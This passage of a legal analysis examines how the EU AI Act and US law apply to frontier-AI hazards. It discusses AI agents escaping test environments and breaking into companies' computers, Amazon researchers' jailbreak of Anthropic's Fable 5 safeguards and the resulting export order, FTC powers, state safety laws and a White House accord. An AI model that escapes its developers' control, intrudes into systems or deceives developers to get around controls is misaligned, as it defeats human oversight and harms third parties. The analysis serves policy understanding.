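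The Act's drafters already knew about the danger. Recital 110 mentions cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and the Code names both among its four risks. But the drafters attached most of the Act's duties to a model's release, and gave less thought to the damage a model could do before anyone outside the company is supposed to use it.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, she told it about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

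In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the companies were legally obliged to report what had happened. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, and Article 3 defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaking into a company's computers is not on the list. The Commission might argue that the agent breached people's right to data protection if it copied personal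 data, but that argument would be much harder to make if it only looked around. The agent was also not yet a product, so the companies could dispute whether the definition applied to it.

The Code covers more than the Act's definition. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have had to report under the Code even if the Act did not require it. A developer that had not signed the Code would have had only the Act's definition to go by and could reasonably have decided not to report.

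### The research exemption

The companies' main defence will probably be that the Act does not apply to research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

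Paragraph 8 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the rules. An agent loose on the internet is in the real world, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had set out to run such a trial. This exception therefore applies more clearly to a company that deliberately tests its product on the public than to one whose test accidentally reaches the internet.

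A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a different answer. The Commission will not apply the Act during testing, the official said, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Companies also use models internally without releasing them. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, considers whether the Act covers this. The Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". He reads this to cover a developer that gives a system to its own staff, and suggests that it may also be enough if people in the EU use the system's output. On his reading, paragraph 6 exempts only systems used solely for scientific research, and paragraph 8 exempts only work done before any deployment, internal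 or external. He still calls the question open because the Act, unlike California's law, does not expressly mention internal use.

This argument would help the Commission if the agents came from systems that staff already used for everyday work, but much less if they came from a model still in testing, because on his reading testing before deployment remains exempt. The argument also fits AI systems better than models, and the phrase "in the Union" is hard to apply to a company whose staff and computers are mostly in America.

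### Applying the Act or stretching it

Even without the official's theory, there is a strong case that the Commission is applying the Act as written, and that case is probably enough to justify the October requests. Both companies already sell models in the EU and owe duties on them. The Commission may ask for any information it needs to check that they comply, and an agent's escape from a test is good evidence of how carefully its developer assesses risk. If the model in a test was already on sale, the exemption for work before release does not cover it.

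The Act also gives the Commission support for duties that begin before release. Article 55 covers systemic risks from the *development* of models as well as from their sale and use. The duty to notify can arise as soon as a developer learns that a training run will pass the threshold, which usually happens well before release. The companies also promised in the Code to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Pistillo points out that under the Code they may continue development only if the risks are acceptable. The people who spoke to Bloomberg appeared to have similar duties in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

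The argument that the Commission is stretching the Act starts with the Act's definitions. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. The official instead asked whether the model had an effect on the market, a test that appears in the definition of systemic risk but not in the definition of placing on the market. The legislators also deliberately exempted research, and both the definition and the exemption depend on whether a model has been released.

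The word "development" in Article 55 also leaves unclear whether the duty applies before a model is released. The Commission can argue that the word would be pointless if the Act ignored everything before release, and EU courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. The companies can answer that a model still in research is not legally a general-purpose model, so the duty must concern flaws that development has left in a released model, or further work on one already on sale. Both readings are reasonable, and the Code does not resolve the question, because a voluntary promise cannot extend the scope of a law, and a company that broke only the promise would not necessarily have broken the Act.

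The official's reading also has a practical weakness. If the rules start to apply only when an agent escapes, a developer has no duty under the Act to prevent the escape, even though the controls that would have helped, such as cutting a test off from the internet, must be in place beforehand. The developer would also not know whether the Act covered a test until it had gone wrong. Employers made a similar complaint about fair notice when OSHA enforced vague rules. The reading based on Article 55 avoids both problems because it requires precautions during development and gives companies advance notice of that duty.

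The companies may also have a defence based on timing. Their duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, after both had disclosed the incidents. A fine for what an agent did in July would look retroactive. The Commission could avoid this objection by basing the fine on failures that continued into August, such as a company's failure to review its framework after the incident.

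The Commission could also settle with the companies. Either could offer to isolate its tests and report future escapes promptly, and the Commission could make the offer binding without deciding whether the research exemption applied. That would protect outsiders sooner than years of litigation would. But other developers, including any that refused to sign the Code, still wouldn't know whether the Act covers their tests.

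## New risks under United States law on AI

Congress has not passed anything like the EU's AI Act, so when federal officials discover a new danger from AI, they have to use laws written for other purposes or persuade companies to cooperate. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, but these mainly require developers to publish and report information.

### Powers that already existed

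*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of federal powers that might apply, by the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the government could not build a full licensing system for frontier models without new legislation, but that several old statutes could do part of the job. It ranked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, first. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used that Act to make developers report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. This continuing duty to report was unusual, because officials had mostly used the same power for one-off surveys of industries important to defence. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

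The survey ranked export controls second and rated new uses of them as likely in the near future. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia a letter barring it from shipping some advanced chips to China and Russia without a licence. It published wider rules on chips that October.

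The survey also discussed whether BIS could stop a developer from publishing a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons. It described the constitutional protection of free speech as the likely main legal obstacle, because courts in the 1990s had struck down export rules that kept people from publishing encryption software. Two years later Commerce sent an "is informed" letter to an AI developer, Anthropic, but lawyers argued mainly about whether the company had exported anything.

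### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

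Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

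On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to give access to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, whose use the order had not restricted.

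Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

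Anthropic replied that same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to such bypasses, known as "jailbreaks", and that new releases would practically stop if every narrow one justified a recall. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that all eight other models tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

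These were Anthropic's own tests, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. If the results are right, Amazon found a gap in a safeguard but no new danger, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The government could answer that one gap might lead to others, and that Fable 5 had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than Haiku 4.5 had. But the government published no evidence that anyone had reached those abilities. The worry about the telecommunications company fits a fear of foreign intelligence services better, but it concerned Mythos 5 and would not explain an order covering Fable 5.

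Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling did not cover the export order. When an official can act against one firm by private letter, outsiders have little evidence for judging the motive.

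### How the order ended

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners.

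Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. As Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he did so after Anthropic agreed to three things:

1. It would look for security risks and deal with them.
2. It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. It would report malicious activity to the government.

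Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. By contrast, even a firm served with a British prohibition notice can appeal to a tribunal.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that Commerce's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, only the commitments seem to explain why the risk was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June.

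### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other, in BIS's regulations, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither provision had an obvious connection to a foreign student in Ohio or a bank in Denmark. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, calls it odd to restrict the whole world under a provision about a few countries. Commerce normally sends "is informed" letters about particular customers, often before it publishes a general rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the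 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Congress exempted export controls under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Commerce had no general duty to invite comments first. But the 2018 Act has its own process for identifying emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed that process, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments do not have to review "is informed" letters as they do licence applications. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon.

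The bigger legal dispute was over the word "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered three things that Commerce might say Anthropic had released.

The model's weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself, but people who use the model over the internet never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers who could repair the safeguards.

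Commerce might instead treat the model's answers as the technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help make. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer nobody has requested gives at most potential access.

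The broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export, would contradict BIS's own advice. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power, but this is not conclusive because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt.

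Commerce's best argument would probably be that enough access to a model could transfer some of the technology through *distillation*, in which a rival laboratory sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule covers only the source code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct that code from the version that runs on a computer. The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because sending the running version abroad is still an export.

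Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use. He thought Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The Harvard essay is more sceptical and calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. Under *Loper Bright* and *Kisor*, a court would have had little reason to defer to a reading that reversed BIS's published opinions without warning.

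Other legal routes had problems. The Biden administration had written a rule adding some model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The emergency law behind American sanctions already covers some cloud services, but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control covering any model that has them, so that every developer would know the limit. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) doubts that rules built for controlling things can govern abilities that people use remotely, so even a published control might need a new statute.

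No court settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it is not a neutral critic of the order. A short-lived order is difficult to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules and keep the power to issue another.

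The order also put pressure on developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. At the House hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In September, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the government to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Developers therefore risk an export order if they stay out of a process whose terms are not public.

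### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much older general power under Section 5 of its statute, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, whatever the product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before a new hazard has hurt anyone.

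In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. In 2024 *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found little sign that the FTC wanted a wider role in AI safety. According to the paper, the agency was more likely to gather information through industry studies, for which it can demand confidential business records without alleging wrongdoing. The 2026 inquiries also gather information but could end in charges.

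In its data security cases, the FTC argued that companies that failed to take reasonable care of personal data were treating consumers unfairly, although no statute told them which measures to use. Most settled and accepted specific security practices and outside audits. In several FTC cases, companies had to delete AI models they had built with illegally collected data. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly require new safeguards or even the deletion of a model.

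The FTC has less power over a company that refuses to settle. It has to prove its case, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking a rule or an order. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company which specific practices to stop. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would be open to the same objection. The FTC would need to name a specific safeguard and show that its absence was likely to injure consumers.

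AI can also harm people who are not its consumers. The statute easily covers someone who loses money because a chatbot misled them, but the victims of a biological weapon, or a company whose computers an escaped agent breaks into, may never have used the product. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* mentions one possible answer, which is that the FTC can sometimes act against a company that gives others the means to deceive people. It also reports that commentators considered the statute an "awkward tool" for dangers to national security.

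### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, became the model for the other two. It covers developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and puts most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects the weights, and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

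The count of training operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The count still excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which is the gap that o1 exposed.

SB 53 also covers a narrower set of hazards than the EU's AI Act. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help someone make weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The electricity-trading agents, which could be a systemic risk in Europe, would probably fall outside this definition unless their conduct amounted to something like theft or extortion.

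The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers must report an incident if stolen weights or loss of control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. They must also report cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into other companies' computers in July 2026 hurt nobody physically, so their developers would have had to report the break-ins only if the agents had also deceived them in this way. SB 53 does cover the risks of developers using their own models internally, which the AI Act leaves unclear. Large developers must assess these risks and regularly send a summary to the state's emergency office.

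The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul made the usual objection to general duties, that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The final text drops the ban and requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends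 the RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
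| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly, from the Department of Technology | A new state office makes rules to implement the Act | From the state emergency agency |

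No official in California or Illinois can demand a new safeguard under these laws. Each state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its duties, but those duties are limited to writing, following, publishing and reporting. California's Department of Technology advises the legislature every year on whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the legislature can make those changes. In the EU, the Commission can change the computation threshold itself, subject to objections.

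New York is harder to judge. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could probably require developers to explain in their frameworks how they keep agents inside their test environments, because that adds detail to a duty the Act already imposes. A rule requiring them to disconnect every test from the internet would be a new safety requirement, and developers would have a good argument that it goes beyond implementing a disclosure law. The office would also find it harder to bring back a general safety standard by rule because legislators had just removed the only one from the text.

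### Whether any law requires adequate safeguards

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is essentially true of the three state laws. California's comes closest, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must therefore consider whether its safeguards are adequate, but it chooses the standard, so it could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

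SB 53's preamble says that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this is a legislative finding and creates no enforceable duty. The Illinois audit doesn't create one either. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the Act, and a developer can comply while using safeguards that the auditor considers poor. The audit could still reveal that a developer breached the Act by ignoring its own framework.

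ARI's statement is too broad as a claim about all law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks. American courts can also find a developer negligent for failing to take reasonable care, and the FTC's unfairness test weighs likely injuries against benefits. Both standards apply to the safeguards themselves, not only the paperwork. But a negligence case normally comes after someone has been harmed, and the FTC must bring cases one company at a time. None of these American laws gives officials a routine power to check whether a model's safeguards are good enough before it is released.

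### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

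1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer also covers models that hack or enter computer systems in ways nobody intended. The companies had disclosed such incidents only that summer, so the accord addressed a newly recognised hazard within about two months. A federal rulemaking would hardly have started by then. The accord has no legal force, though Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

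The companies accepted some deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have their own minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The outside auditors are due a year before Illinois requires them, and unlike the Illinois auditors, they are supposed to assess whether the controls work.

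The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A signatory that falsely claimed to have the promised controls could face an FTC case for deception. California also bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company that openly left the accord would probably not be breaking any law.
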